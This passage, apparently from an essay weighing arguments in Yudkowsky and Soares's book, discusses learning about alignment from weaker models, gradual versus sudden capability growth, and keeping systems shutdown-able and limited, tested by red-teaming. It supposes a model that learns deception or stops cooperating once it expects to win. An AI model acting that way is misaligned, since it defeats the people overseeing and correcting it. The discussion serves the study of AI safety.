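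Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can still learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. McFadden's work on BART supports this distinction. He had only one opening to predict, but he could learn how people choose from the trips they already took. Researchers might likewise study how training produces deception in weak models and use what they learn to predict the behavior of stronger ones. This would work only if the mechanism stayed the same as capability grew, and they would need evidence from models of many different strengths to show that it does.

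Clara Collier argued in a 2025 review for *Asterisk* that the book relies on a sudden jump in ability but doesn't defend it. If abilities grow slowly, each new system differs only a little from one people have already tested, and earlier systems can help check it. Defenders answer that some system will still be the first one able to win, however small the step that leads to it. Small steps do make extrapolation more reliable, since most relations change little over a short distance. But a system's reasons for cooperating could change abruptly when it first expects to win, even if its abilities have grown smoothly.

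Builders could also try to keep O at zero by limiting what a system can reach and making sure people can shut it down. They would then need to know only that these limits hold, not what the system would do if the limits failed. This is easier to test, because researchers can ask a system or a team of experts to try to break the limits while failure is still harmless. Researchers need to repeat the test for each stronger system.

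Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't reach after launch. Probes sometimes fail, but the laws of motion are the same in the laboratory and in space, so engineers can predict a great deal about a flight before it happens. Nobody has an equally reliable law for how a model's aims depend on its training.
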